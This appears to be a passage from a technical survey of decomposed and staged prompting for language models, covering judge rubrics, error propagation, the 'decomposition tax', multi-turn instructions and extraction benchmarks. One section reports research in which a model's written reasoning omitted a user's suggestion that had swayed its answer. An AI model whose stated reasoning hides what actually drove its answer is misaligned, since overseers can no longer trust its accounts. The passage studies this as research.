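Under both methods, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human grades on all seven sets that used graded scales. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria left out. On essays by language learners, for example, 36.3% of the human grades were at level 4 or 5, but none of the language models gave these levels more than 4.2% of the time. Asking about each criterion separately would not supply a missing convention. This explanation is tentative, because a second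 classifier, Perplexity's Decider, had the same criteria as the other judges and matched the human grades on these essays almost as often as individual raters did.

### Two grades or three

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied rubrics for long research reports written by AI systems. Nine people and three judge models graded each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement between the models and the people, measured as the average F1 across the grades, was 0.53 to 0.57. With only two grades, it was higher, at 0.72 to 0.76.

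Sharma and colleagues got this result by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" in the existing grades, without asking the judges a new yes-or-no question. Merging two grades can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Random guessing also scores higher with fewer grades, at about 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three if all grades were equally common. The higher figure is useful to someone who needs only two grades, but it does not show that yes-or-no questions improve a model's judgement.

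Two other experiments in the same paper changed the wording of the criteria. Adding short, human-written examples raised agreement by 1.2 to 3.6 points. Having a language model expand the criteria with qualifications and examples lowered it by 15 to 22 points. A longer definition can make grading worse if the additions change what the criterion means.

Yes-or-no criteria can also be unclear about what a yes or a no means. A reply passes one criterion in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this criterion on an invented reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed, but then marked the criterion as met.

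### Agreement among models and agreement with people

In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether clearer rubrics make judge models more accurate or only more consistent with each other. Five judges from three companies graded news summaries from the SummEval dataset. The researchers found the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. They gave Claude the disputed cases and the judges' reasons, but no human grades.

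The rewritten rubric raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. Their agreement with human experts, measured by how similarly the judges and experts ranked the summaries, did not detectably change. It was 0.501 with the original rubric and 0.494 with the rewritten one. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

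The experiment also included a version that split the original rubric into a list of smaller criteria without clarifying it. The judges still gave one score for each quality, such as coherence, so this tested the effect of splitting up the definition without splitting up the task. On the news summaries, agreement among the judges fell slightly, to 0.556. Agreement with the experts fell to 0.480, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

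When Opus 5.5 rewrote randomly chosen parts of the rest of the rubric, agreement among the judges was 0.572, close to that with the original rubric. Agreement with the experts was 0.516, higher than with the targeted rewriting, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Han and Kim suggest that the targeted rewriting settled ambiguities without information about what the human experts had meant. If a criterion has two reasonable readings, a rewrite can lead every judge to agree on the wrong one. They recommend using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human grades or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

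## What is lost between stages

Splitting a task can lower a model's score as well as raise it. Mistakes in one stage carry over to the next, and a later stage may lack information that was in the original task. Either problem can outweigh the benefit of narrower questions.

### Mistakes that carry over

Suppose a two-stage extraction method works like ChatIE. Stage one finds 85% of the relevant types, and stage two extracts 90% of the items under those types. If every type has about the same number of items, then

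recall = 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765.

Recall is at most about 77%, because the program never queries the types that stage one missed. A third stage that kept 90% of the remaining items would lower that maximum to about 69%.

A staged method has lower recall than a single prompt whenever the product of its stages' recalls is below the single prompt's recall. If the first stage finds the types that cover about 85% of the items, the second stage has to find about 94% of the items under those types to match a single prompt that finds 80%. If the single prompt finds 90%, the staged method has lower recall even with a perfect second stage. On DuIE2.0, ChatGPT's recall with a single prompt was only 7.7%, so ChatIE could miss many items at each stage and still find more overall.

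Stage one can also name types that the text does not contain, and anything the model extracts under them lowers precision.

In a strict pipeline, later evidence cannot correct an earlier decision. The survey *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025) describes this problem in systems that first classify an event and then look for its participants. If stage one labels the event in "The army fired its commander" as an attack because of the word "fired", stage two will look for a weapon and a target. The word "commander" could have shown that the event was a dismissal, but stage two cannot change the label.

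*LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) compared one step with two on incident reports from the French power grid. Asking for complete triples in one step gave an F1 of 0.26, while finding the entities first and then classifying the relations between them gave 0.23. The paper suggests that errors carried over between stages. This explanation is plausible, although a gap of 0.03 on 80 reports is weak evidence and neither method was better on every measure. In separate tests, Gemma 3 27B had an F1 of 0.57 for entities and 0.70 for relations. A triple needs two correct entities and the right relation, and 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.70 is about 0.23, which is close to the two-step score, though partly by luck because F1 scores are not probabilities.

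A sub-question can also be the wrong one to ask. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe this with a simple model of step-by-step reasoning:

e_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) e_(k−1) − γ_k ε_k

Here e_k is the error in the model's working answer after step k, α_k is how well the sub-question targets that error, γ_k is how far the model revises its answer, and ε_k is random error in answering the sub-question. With γ = 0.5 and no random error, a good sub-question with α = 0.8 leaves 60% of the previous error. An irrelevant one with α = 0 leaves all of it, and a misleading one with α = −0.4 increases the error to 120% of its previous size.

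Jin and colleagues also had reasoning models work out the hidden rules of games from records of play. Two annotators attributed 3% to 14% of the failures, depending on the game and model, to badly chosen sub-tasks. Most of the rest came from wrong answers to reasonable sub-tasks. The models worked through the sub-tasks in one chain of thought, so the figures may differ when each sub-task is a separate call.

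### One extraction step or two

Splitting an extraction task can improve one part of the result and worsen another. *RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to extract regulations from 20 US state documents about PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. For each regulation, the model had to fill in values, such as the products covered, and quote the passage that supported each value.

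In joint extraction, the model had to find values and passages in one step. In sequential extraction, it had to find the values first and then the passages. In a third method, it had to find values and passages together, but handled the regulations separately from general facts about the document, such as its title and date.

| Method | Valid outputs, of 20 | Recall of regulations | F1 for regulations | Value score | Passage score |
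|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 19 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Sequential | 18 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Regulations separately | 16 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Sequential extraction found more of the regulations, but its values were less accurate. These results may be connected, because the value score covers only the regulations a method found, so finding extra, difficult ones can lower it. Multiplying recall by the value score gives rough overall figures of 0.59 for joint extraction and 0.61 for sequential, which are nearly equal. Circi and colleagues also left invalid outputs out of the averages, so each method's scores cover a slightly different set of documents.

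They also tried a separate prompt for each general fact about the document. This had no clear overall advantage, and most of these facts needed context from elsewhere.

*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) split its task by document instead, comparing one prompt for a whole set of papers with a separate prompt for each paper. Separate prompts raised average F1 from 38.1 to 48.3 on records with several connected fields. On simpler fields, they lowered it from 69.6 to 63.0, perhaps because the other papers contained useful clues. The gains shrank sharply or became losses when the model had to use the extracted lists to give a final answer.

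### How much a message can contain

A stage can do exactly what its prompt asks and still leave out something that a later stage needs. Information theory sets a limit here. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M a message computed from C. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A message computed from the context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does.

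*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this inequality to argue that a single call with the full context can do at least as well as a later stage that receives only the message. In principle, the single call could compute the same message and then apply the later stage's rule to it.

But the inequality applies to the best possible use of the context, and real models often fall short of that. *PACE* (2026) points out that the argument assumes that both set-ups use the same total amount of reasoning and that the model reasons as well over long contexts as over short ones. The second assumption failed for the small model that read Chinese bidding documents. That model did better when its prompt left out the instructions for 15 irrelevant document types. Whether splitting lowers a score therefore depends on what the message leaves out and on how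 well the model can use the full context.

### The decomposition tax

In September 2026, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured the cost of leaving the original problem out of later stages. They ran two versions of the same pipeline on maths problems. In the strict version, the first stage receives the problem, and each later stage receives only the output of the stage before it. In the full version, the later stages also receive the original problem. The model, the stages, their prompts and the limit on output length stay the same. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy:

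TAX = acc(full) − acc(strict)

The main pipeline has four stages. The first lists the numbers in the problem and what it asks for, the next writes the arithmetic expressions to compute, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. Bu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems from GSM-Hard, a harder version of the primary-school problems in GSM8K, and 200 from MATH-500, which covers more advanced mathematics. For comparison, they also gave each model the whole problem in a single call with a chain of thought.

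The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, for the model with the largest tax and for the three newest models in the study.

| Model | Strict | Full | Tax, in points | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 37.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 22.5 | 81.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 | 71.0 |

Of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline under the standard output limit, 17 had a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

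Giving the problem back to the later stages did not make splitting worthwhile. The full version of the four-stage pipeline scored 12 points below the single call on average and beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons. Across all the pipelines in the study, when the single call led the strict version by more than five points, the full version typically closed 63% of the gap. Mistakes carried over from earlier stages probably explain some of the remaining gap.

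The full version also has longer prompts, and extra text sometimes helps by itself, as filler did for Gemini 3 Pro on two-hop questions. To test for this, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo control on GSM-Hard with three models. They gave the later stages the problem with every word, or every word but one, replaced by a blank, keeping the layout and the number of words. This added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem, yet accuracy was 0.5 to 1 point lower than in the strict version, so the later stages needed the problem's content.

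The three models needed nearly all of the problem's text to recover their accuracy. Accuracy barely improved when half of the words were visible, and with three-quarters visible, the models recovered between 15% and 40% of the accuracy they recovered with the whole problem. A gradual improvement would have been surprising, because maths problems are usually impossible to solve with half the words missing.

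Bu and colleagues did not run the placebo on MATH-500, where the largest losses occurred. They also did not let the strict version spend the extra tokens on more reasoning or a second attempt. Each strict stage receives only the output just before it, so the tax includes the effect of losing earlier outputs as well as the problem.

Many staged methods, including least-to-most prompting and ChatIE, lose less than the strict version because their later calls keep more of the context. Decomposed Prompting is closer to the strict version because each sub-task prompt receives only its own part of the question.

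### What reduces the loss

How much is lost depends largely on what one stage passes to the next. In an invented problem, Ana has three times as many coins as Ben, they have 48 together, and the question is how many Ana has. If the first stage passes on only the numbers and the question, the next stage receives 3, 48 and "How many coins does Ana have?", with no indication of what the 3 means. If the first stage also passes on that Ana has three times as many coins as Ben and that 48 is their total, the next stage has enough information to calculate that Ana has 36.

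Bu and colleagues tested this by varying the instructions for one stage of a three-stage pipeline. The stage passed on either the numbers and the question alone, or those plus "every relationship stated between them". It wrote its output as a list or as prose. The table shows the tax for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, in points.

| What the stage passes on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
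| Numbers and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

When the output was a list, keeping the relationships lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. On MATH-500, using prose helped almost as much on average, though not for every model. Because the tax is a difference, it would also fall if the full version got worse, so a developer should also check the pipeline's accuracy.

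A developer can also show a later stage the original problem again. If only one stage can receive it, the best choice may be the stage just after information is lost. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline whose second stage passed on too little. For all seven models on both benchmarks, giving the problem to the third stage worked better than giving it to the second. With Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, giving it to the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while giving it to the third raised accuracy by 23.5 points, almost as much as giving it to every later stage (25 points).

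It is harder to predict which stage will lose the most. Bu and colleagues expected large losses in stages that could only write down an expression, and none in stages that were free to reason. This pattern did not hold in new pipelines, so developers have to test the stages one at a time.

*Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) found a similar benefit from keeping a link to the original text. Splitting the task into stages helped a model find more facts about materials in scientific papers, but the model also reported more values that the papers did not contain. Adding source tracking to the staged version raised precision to 0.934 and recall to 0.968, both higher than with a single pass.

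The size of the tax may be specific to mathematics. On a last-letter task like the one Zhou and colleagues used for least-to-most prompting, Bu and colleagues found a smaller tax than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons they could make, though these covered only two models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the first stage dropped the answer options, so the last stage could not name the right letter. They excluded MMLU because the scoring program could not read most of the outputs.

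A bad decomposition can therefore hide an ability. Gemma 3 12B solves 79.5% of the MATH-500 problems in one call, but an evaluator who ran only the strict pipeline would report 15.0% and might conclude that the model was bad at maths. Capability is defined by the best result across all ways of asking, so testing a pipeline alongside a single prompt cannot lower the estimate, but testing only the pipeline can seriously underestimate the model.

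### Instructions that arrive over several turns

Models also do worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit, but this is a different problem from splitting a complete task. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) divided complete instructions into short pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only reveals in later turns that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

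Across 15 models and six tasks, such as writing code and solving maths problems, average performance was 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list kept 95% of the original performance, so rewording the instruction into pieces had little to do with the drop.

Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less reliable. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those early answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had similar losses.

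Whoever splits a task into sub-questions knows the whole task, and the model should be able to answer each question when it is asked. In these conversations, the model could not reliably answer the first message and did not know what was still to come. Laban and Hayashi also tested a task without this difficulty, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a German document as it arrived two sentences at a time. Both did at least as well as when they received the whole document at once, so several turns alone do not cause the loss.

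Staged prompts that share one conversation may still have part of the problem, since a wrong early answer stays in the context. This could be one reason Parekh and colleagues' conversational version of ChatIE scored lower than separate calls.

As with the decomposition tax, repeating the information helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% with the full instruction and 59.1% when it arrived in pieces. A final message that restated all the pieces raised the lower score to 76.6%. The earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation, which may be why the score didn't fully recover.

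Further training can remove much of the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to wait for missing details and then answer as if they had received everything at once. Llama 3.1 8B's score on maths problems revealed in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about what the original model scored when given all the pieces together. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also attribute the loss to a breakdown in communication rather than a lack of ability. They reduced it by adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions.

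### Accuracy and faithfulness

Hiding the original question from some stages can also have a benefit. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examines whether it makes a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The researchers, from Anthropic and the University of Oxford, compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

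The first method was an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model wrote and answered its own sub-questions in one context. In the third, called factored decomposition, the model answered each sub-question in a separate context without the original question. A final call then received the original question and all the sub-answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an error in the reasoning | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
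|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The model's accuracy was 3.8 points lower when it answered sub-questions in separate contexts than when it answered them in one context. It sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, and it could not always fix it. The accuracy gap is an early measurement of something close to the decomposition tax, but the two methods also differed in the number of calls. Bu and colleagues kept the calls the same and changed only what each stage received.

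In one test of faithfulness, Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into the reasoning and had the model continue from there. If the final answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied much on the reasoning. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, even when the suggestion had influenced its answer. Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning on both tests, probably because the model could not see the suggestion while answering them. In a third test, where the correct option in every worked example was A, the methods did not clearly differ.

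The first test also measures how easily mistakes carry over. When a model relies on its intermediate answers, they are better evidence of how it reached its final answer, but an error in one of them is also more likely to change that answer.

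## How the gain changes as models get stronger

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct questions with sub-questions on nine models. Sub-questions raised the scores of six open models by about ten percentage points on average, but did little or nothing for three stronger commercial models, most likely because those models already work through the steps in writing before they answer. The pattern does not hold for every task, and splitting still helps some recent models with extraction.

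### Nine models and one set of sub-questions

The study used 1,433 questions from six multi-hop datasets, and the models had to answer from memory. Each question had a fixed series of sub-questions. For example, to find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, a model would name the founding members, then their capitals, and then the northernmost of those. A language model drafted the sub-questions, and the researchers checked them all by hand so that bad sub-questions would not cause wrong answers.

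Each model answered every question in three ways. The direct prompt asked for only the final answer, on one line. The second prompt listed all the sub-questions, and the model answered them in order in one reply. The third method used a separate call for each sub-question, with earlier answers filled in but without the original question. A last call combined the answers.

The table shows accuracy with the direct prompt, in percent, and the change in percentage points with each kind of splitting. The figures are averages over the six datasets.

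| Model | Direct | Sub-questions in one call | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.9 | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.8 | +10.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.3 | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1 | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2 | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
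| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The contrast is sharpest on Bamboogle, a set of 123 two-hop questions. Qwen2.5 72B answered 31.7% correctly when asked directly, and gained 26.8 points with the sub-questions in one call and 29.3 with separate calls. GPT-5.1 started at 84.6% and gained only 3.2 and 2.4 points, or four and three questions. On MuSiQue, a harder dataset, GPT-5.1 gained 0.4 points with one call and lost 7.8 with separate calls.

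The gain does not shrink steadily as models improve. Llama 3.3 70B answered almost twice as many questions correctly as Llama 3.1 8B when asked directly, yet it gained slightly more from sub-questions asked in one call. The gain is present in the open models and disappears only in the commercial ones, so something other than general ability may explain the change.

### Why the gain disappears

One difference between the models is whether they reason before answering. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort under all three methods, so its direct answers also came after a hidden chain of thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model. Models like Llama 3.3 70B have no hidden reasoning stage and were told to write only the final answer, so they could write down intermediate results only when given sub-questions. Madhwal and colleagues did not test a single prompt that let the open models reason,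 so those models' gains may come from writing out the steps rather than from the sub-questions.

The one-call version also included worked examples, which the direct prompt lacked. The examples can't explain the whole gain, because the version with separate calls had none and helped most of the open models about as much.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have internalised the chains of reasoning that the sub-questions spell out, so they split the task themselves. For example, a reasoning model asked when the world's largest coffeehouse chain opened its first location can write "Starbucks" in its hidden reasoning and then look up the date. Supplying "What is the world's largest coffeehouse chain?" as a first sub-question only repeats a step the model would have taken anyway.

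"Internalised" could also mean that a model combines the facts without writing anything, as Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did in the tests that required immediate answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities, because GPT-5.1 could always reason in writing.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, show how much the measured benefit of chain of thought depends on the baseline. They used two baselines. For the "requested" baseline, they asked the model for its final answer without any working. For the "forced" baseline, they began the answer for the model and cut it off after at most 16 tokens, which left no room to reason.

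Many models reasoned even when told not to. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models, ran with its reasoning mode off. When asked for only the final answer, it still wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of a set of competition maths problems, and all 80 of the long answers checked contained a reasoning step. Chain of thought raised its score on the maths problems by 2.7 points over the requested baseline, where it was asked for only the answer, and by 16.0 points over the forced baseline.

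The choice of baseline can even reverse the apparent trend. On GSM8K, the primary-school maths problems, Ariel and colleagues found that models with higher baseline accuracy gained less from chain of thought relative to the requested baseline, and more relative to the forced one. These experiments did not involve sub-questions, but the same problem affects any comparison with a "direct" answer. A small gain may mean that the model doesn't need the intermediate steps, or that it wrote them in both conditions.

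The better baseline depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether to split a task should compare the staged version with the model as it will run in practice, including any reasoning. The forced baseline is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Some flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so a researcher has to construct this baseline deliberately.

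Strong models also have less room to improve. GPT-5.1 could have gained at most 15.4 points on Bamboogle with any method. Putting the sub-questions in one call raised its score by 3.2 points and Qwen2.5 72B's by 26.8. The two models differed much less in the share of errors eliminated, which was about a fifth for GPT-5.1 and about two-fifths for Qwen2.5 72B.

But this kind of ceiling cannot explain the results on MuSiQue. GPT-5.1 got 46% of the questions wrong and still gained almost nothing, and Qwen2.5 72B gained only about three points even though it got 77% wrong when asked directly. Missing knowledge is a better explanation there, since a sub-question cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

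Splitting can also remove a shortcut. Asked for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered the Wilshire Grand Center. Given sub-questions, it correctly named California but then chose the shorter Salesforce Tower. Madhwal and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model reached the right answer without the steps, perhaps by association. If so, the direct score overstates how well the model can combine facts, and the staged score is lower because the shortcut no longer works.

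Chance is another possible explanation. A model that is unsure which building is taller may give different answers on different attempts. For GPT-5.1, putting the sub-questions in one call corrected wrong answers about as often as it made right answers wrong, as one would expect if many of these answers were close to guesses.

All three commercial models did worse with separate calls than with one call. They received each sub-question without the original question, so the result fits the decomposition tax, which Bu and colleagues also found in newer models. The lack of worked examples may also have contributed.

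### Disagreement as a sign of error

Even when sub-questions do not improve a model's answers, they can help show which answers to distrust. Madhwal and colleagues propose disagreement-based abstention, in which a program asks the model the question directly, asks it again through sub-questions, and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the two answers conflict.

The published figures for MuSiQue imply that GPT-5.1's direct answer was right about 70% of the time when it matched the one-call version's answer, and about 24% of the time when it did not. The program can compare the two answers without an answer key or further training.

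The researchers compared the method with asking the model whether it was sure of its answer, and scored both by F1 for detecting wrong direct answers. With GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle, disagreement with the one-call version scored 0.73 and the "are you sure?" question scored 0.47. On CRAG, another dataset, disagreement scored only 0.53 and the question scored 0.66. GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer on CRAG both directly and in the one-call version, and the method can't detect such errors. Abstaining when either test flagged an answer worked better than using either test alone, with an F1 of 0.75.

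Madhwal and colleagues argue that this use of sub-questions becomes more valuable as models get stronger. They base this on correct direct answers, where the ratio of answers that match the staged answer to answers that don't is much higher for the strongest models. But this ratio rises whenever a model's two answers match more often, even if matching is unrelated to correctness.

A better measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting as half. Ranking answers at random would score 0.5. Averaged over the six datasets, disagreement with the one-call version scored 0.73 for GPT-5.1, 0.75 for Qwen3 8B and 0.79 for Llama 3.3 70B. Disagreement therefore helped identify wrong answers for all three models, but it was no more useful for the strongest model than for the others.

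Repeating the direct question may work just as well for strong models. In one test on three datasets, the researchers sampled seven direct answers and abstained if too few agreed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, repetition had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for checking for disagreement with the sub-questions. The sub-questions did better for the three open models. The comparison slightly favours repetition, because the researchers chose the agreement threshold that gave it the best F1 on the same questions.

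A disagreement between the two methods also doesn't show which answer, if either, is right. Madhwal and colleagues report that both answers were wrong in 67% of GPT-5.1's disagreements. That figure seems to include questions where both methods gave the same wrong answer, because the breakdown fits about 450 cases, while the agreement rates imply only about 280 disagreements. On those figures, roughly half of the true disagreements had two wrong answers. The method also used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct question, while asking "are you sure?" used 1.3 times as many.

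### When a chain of thought is enough

If reasoning models gain less because they write their own steps, the gain should shrink most on tasks where an ordinary chain of thought already does well. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of which tasks those are. It tested several kinds of decomposition on GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model. In the version shown here, which uses separate calls, the model wrote a plan of sub-tasks, then carried out each one in a call that included the original question and earlier results. The table shows scores out of 100.

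| Task | Immediate answer | Chain of thought | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 32.8 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 17.1 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 83.6 | 86.2 | 84.3 |
| HotpotQA (questions about supplied texts) | 60.3 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Story with answers to 5 trivia questions | 46.5 | 49.6 | 64.3 |
| Story with answers to 10 trivia questions | 51.4 | 51.3 | 63.9 |

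Chain of thought greatly improved performance on the maths problems, and separate calls did slightly worse than chain of thought. Without the chain-of-thought results for comparison, splitting would have appeared to produce a 58-point gain on GSM8K. A reasoning model would probably gain nothing from this kind of splitting, because it already writes a chain of thought.

By contrast, thinking step by step hardly helped when the model had to write a coherent story that mentioned the answers to all the trivia questions. Separate calls raised the score by 12 to 15 points over chain of thought, perhaps because the model could answer the questions before it had to write the story. Splitting might still help a reasoning model on this kind of task, although newer models are trained to reason at much greater length than GPT-4o mini did and may already answer the questions before writing.

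Liu and colleagues also built a system in which the model chooses a method for each question, checks the result and tries another method if its confidence is low. About 85% of the final answers came from methods that call the model only once. On the programming tasks, this system scored 88.6% with about 850 tokens per problem. The best fixed method, which alternates between reasoning and small sub-tasks, scored 90.1% but used about 3,400 tokens per problem. The model's choices are weak evidence about which method is best, because the prompt described the kinds of task each method suits.

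Another experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write plans for MATH problems and carry them out, varying the model size for each step. Using a larger model improved accuracy much more when it carried out the plan than when it wrote it. At all three sizes, versions trained to reason were also better at carrying out the plan, though the 14-billion-parameter one wrote more plans in an invalid format than its ordinary counterpart. Stronger models make a staged method work better, but the experiment did not test each size with one prompt for the whole task, so it cannot show whether the gain from splitting grows or shrinks as models get stronger.

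### When extra structure confuses a weaker model

Weaker models don't always benefit more from a detailed prompt, although the nine-model comparison might suggest that they do. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026) found an exception when testing nine commercial models on 49 handwritten maternity records from South Africa. Each model received an image of the form and a template to fill in. One version of the template listed the allowed answers for fields with fixed options, such as "Positive" and "Negative", and the plainer version left them out.

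The lists helped most models with those fields. GPT-5.4's F1, averaged so that rare answers counted as much as common ones, was 0.56 with the lists and 0.30 without them. But GPT-5 Mini did worse with the lists, scoring 0.15 instead of 0.24. Its accuracy over the whole form also rose from 57% to 71% with the plainer template, which had no lists. When it was given the lists, it often copied out the whole list instead of choosing an answer.

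Pather and colleagues write that Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model, also did better with the plainer template, but their tables show its accuracy falling from 65% to 59%. So the exception holds for only one of the nine models.

Both templates used a single call, so this experiment doesn't directly test staging. It does show that a model can benefit from extra structure in a prompt only if it can use that structure. A list of options specifies the task more clearly, but it also gives the model more to interpret. A separate question for each field might have given GPT-5 Mini the same information in a form it could handle.

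### Where gains persist

The clearest examples of recent models that still benefit from splitting a task come from extraction. The gains are often small, as in the event-detection tests by Parekh and colleagues, but they are larger on some tasks.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EmpiriGraph-Psy*, used GPT-5.4 to turn 210 psychology abstracts into graphs of each study's findings. The nodes are variables, such as ethical leadership and employees' behaviour. The links show whether one variable affects another, merely varies with it, is a narrower part of it, or changes the strength of a relationship. The staged version first finds the variables, then merges synonyms and separates broad concepts from narrow ones. Next, it picks out the sentences containing evidence, extracts the relations, and checks them.

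The researchers compared this with two prompts that each used a single call. One defined the relation types and asked for the finished graph, and the other described all five stages.

| GPT-5.4 prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.566 | 0.606 | 0.528 |
| Five stages described in one call | 0.691 | 0.698 | 0.658 |
| Five stages in separate calls | 0.754 | 0.714 | 0.694 |

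Describing the stages in a single call accounted for 0.130 of the 0.166 gain, or nearly four-fifths. Separate calls added the other 0.036, mostly through higher precision. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without building a pipeline. The cause of the larger gain is less clear, because the description contains criteria for a good graph and an instruction to check the answer, as well as a way to divide the work.

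GPT-5.4 did not do all of this on its own, even though it is a reasoning model. One reason may be that the right steps are less obvious here than in a two-hop question. Finding out when the largest coffeehouse chain opened requires identifying the chain first, but a request for a graph doesn't imply that the model should merge synonyms before it looks for relations. Zhao and colleagues also set reasoning effort to low, and a higher setting might have narrowed the gap. They ran the direct prompt only on GPT-5.4, so their results don't show whether weaker models gain more.

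Splitting can also help when a question has a long list of answers. *REAP* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from a model's memory, such as which countries border a given country. With Mistral-24B, a mid-sized open model, average F1 across fact types fell from 0.65 to 0.59 when the system asked for everything in a single pass. The largest drop was on award winners, where F1 fell from 0.25 to zero because the single pass missed so many names. Removing a different stage, which checks whether a question has any answer, lowered the average slightly more, to 0.57. That stage does much the same job as the first stage of ChatIE.

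## Whose ability a staged score measures

When a person writes the sub-questions, part of a staged score may be due to that person's work. In the nine-model comparison by Madhwal and colleagues, for example, a model given the sub-questions about the northernmost capital still had to recall and compare the facts, but it didn't have to work out which facts it needed.

A staged score can be interpreted in two ways. On the masking view, the model had the ability all along and the single prompt hid it. On the planning view, working out the steps is part of the task, so only the model together with its sub-questions has the ability. The two views differ largely over what a test is meant to measure, and which is better depends on the task.

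### The masking view

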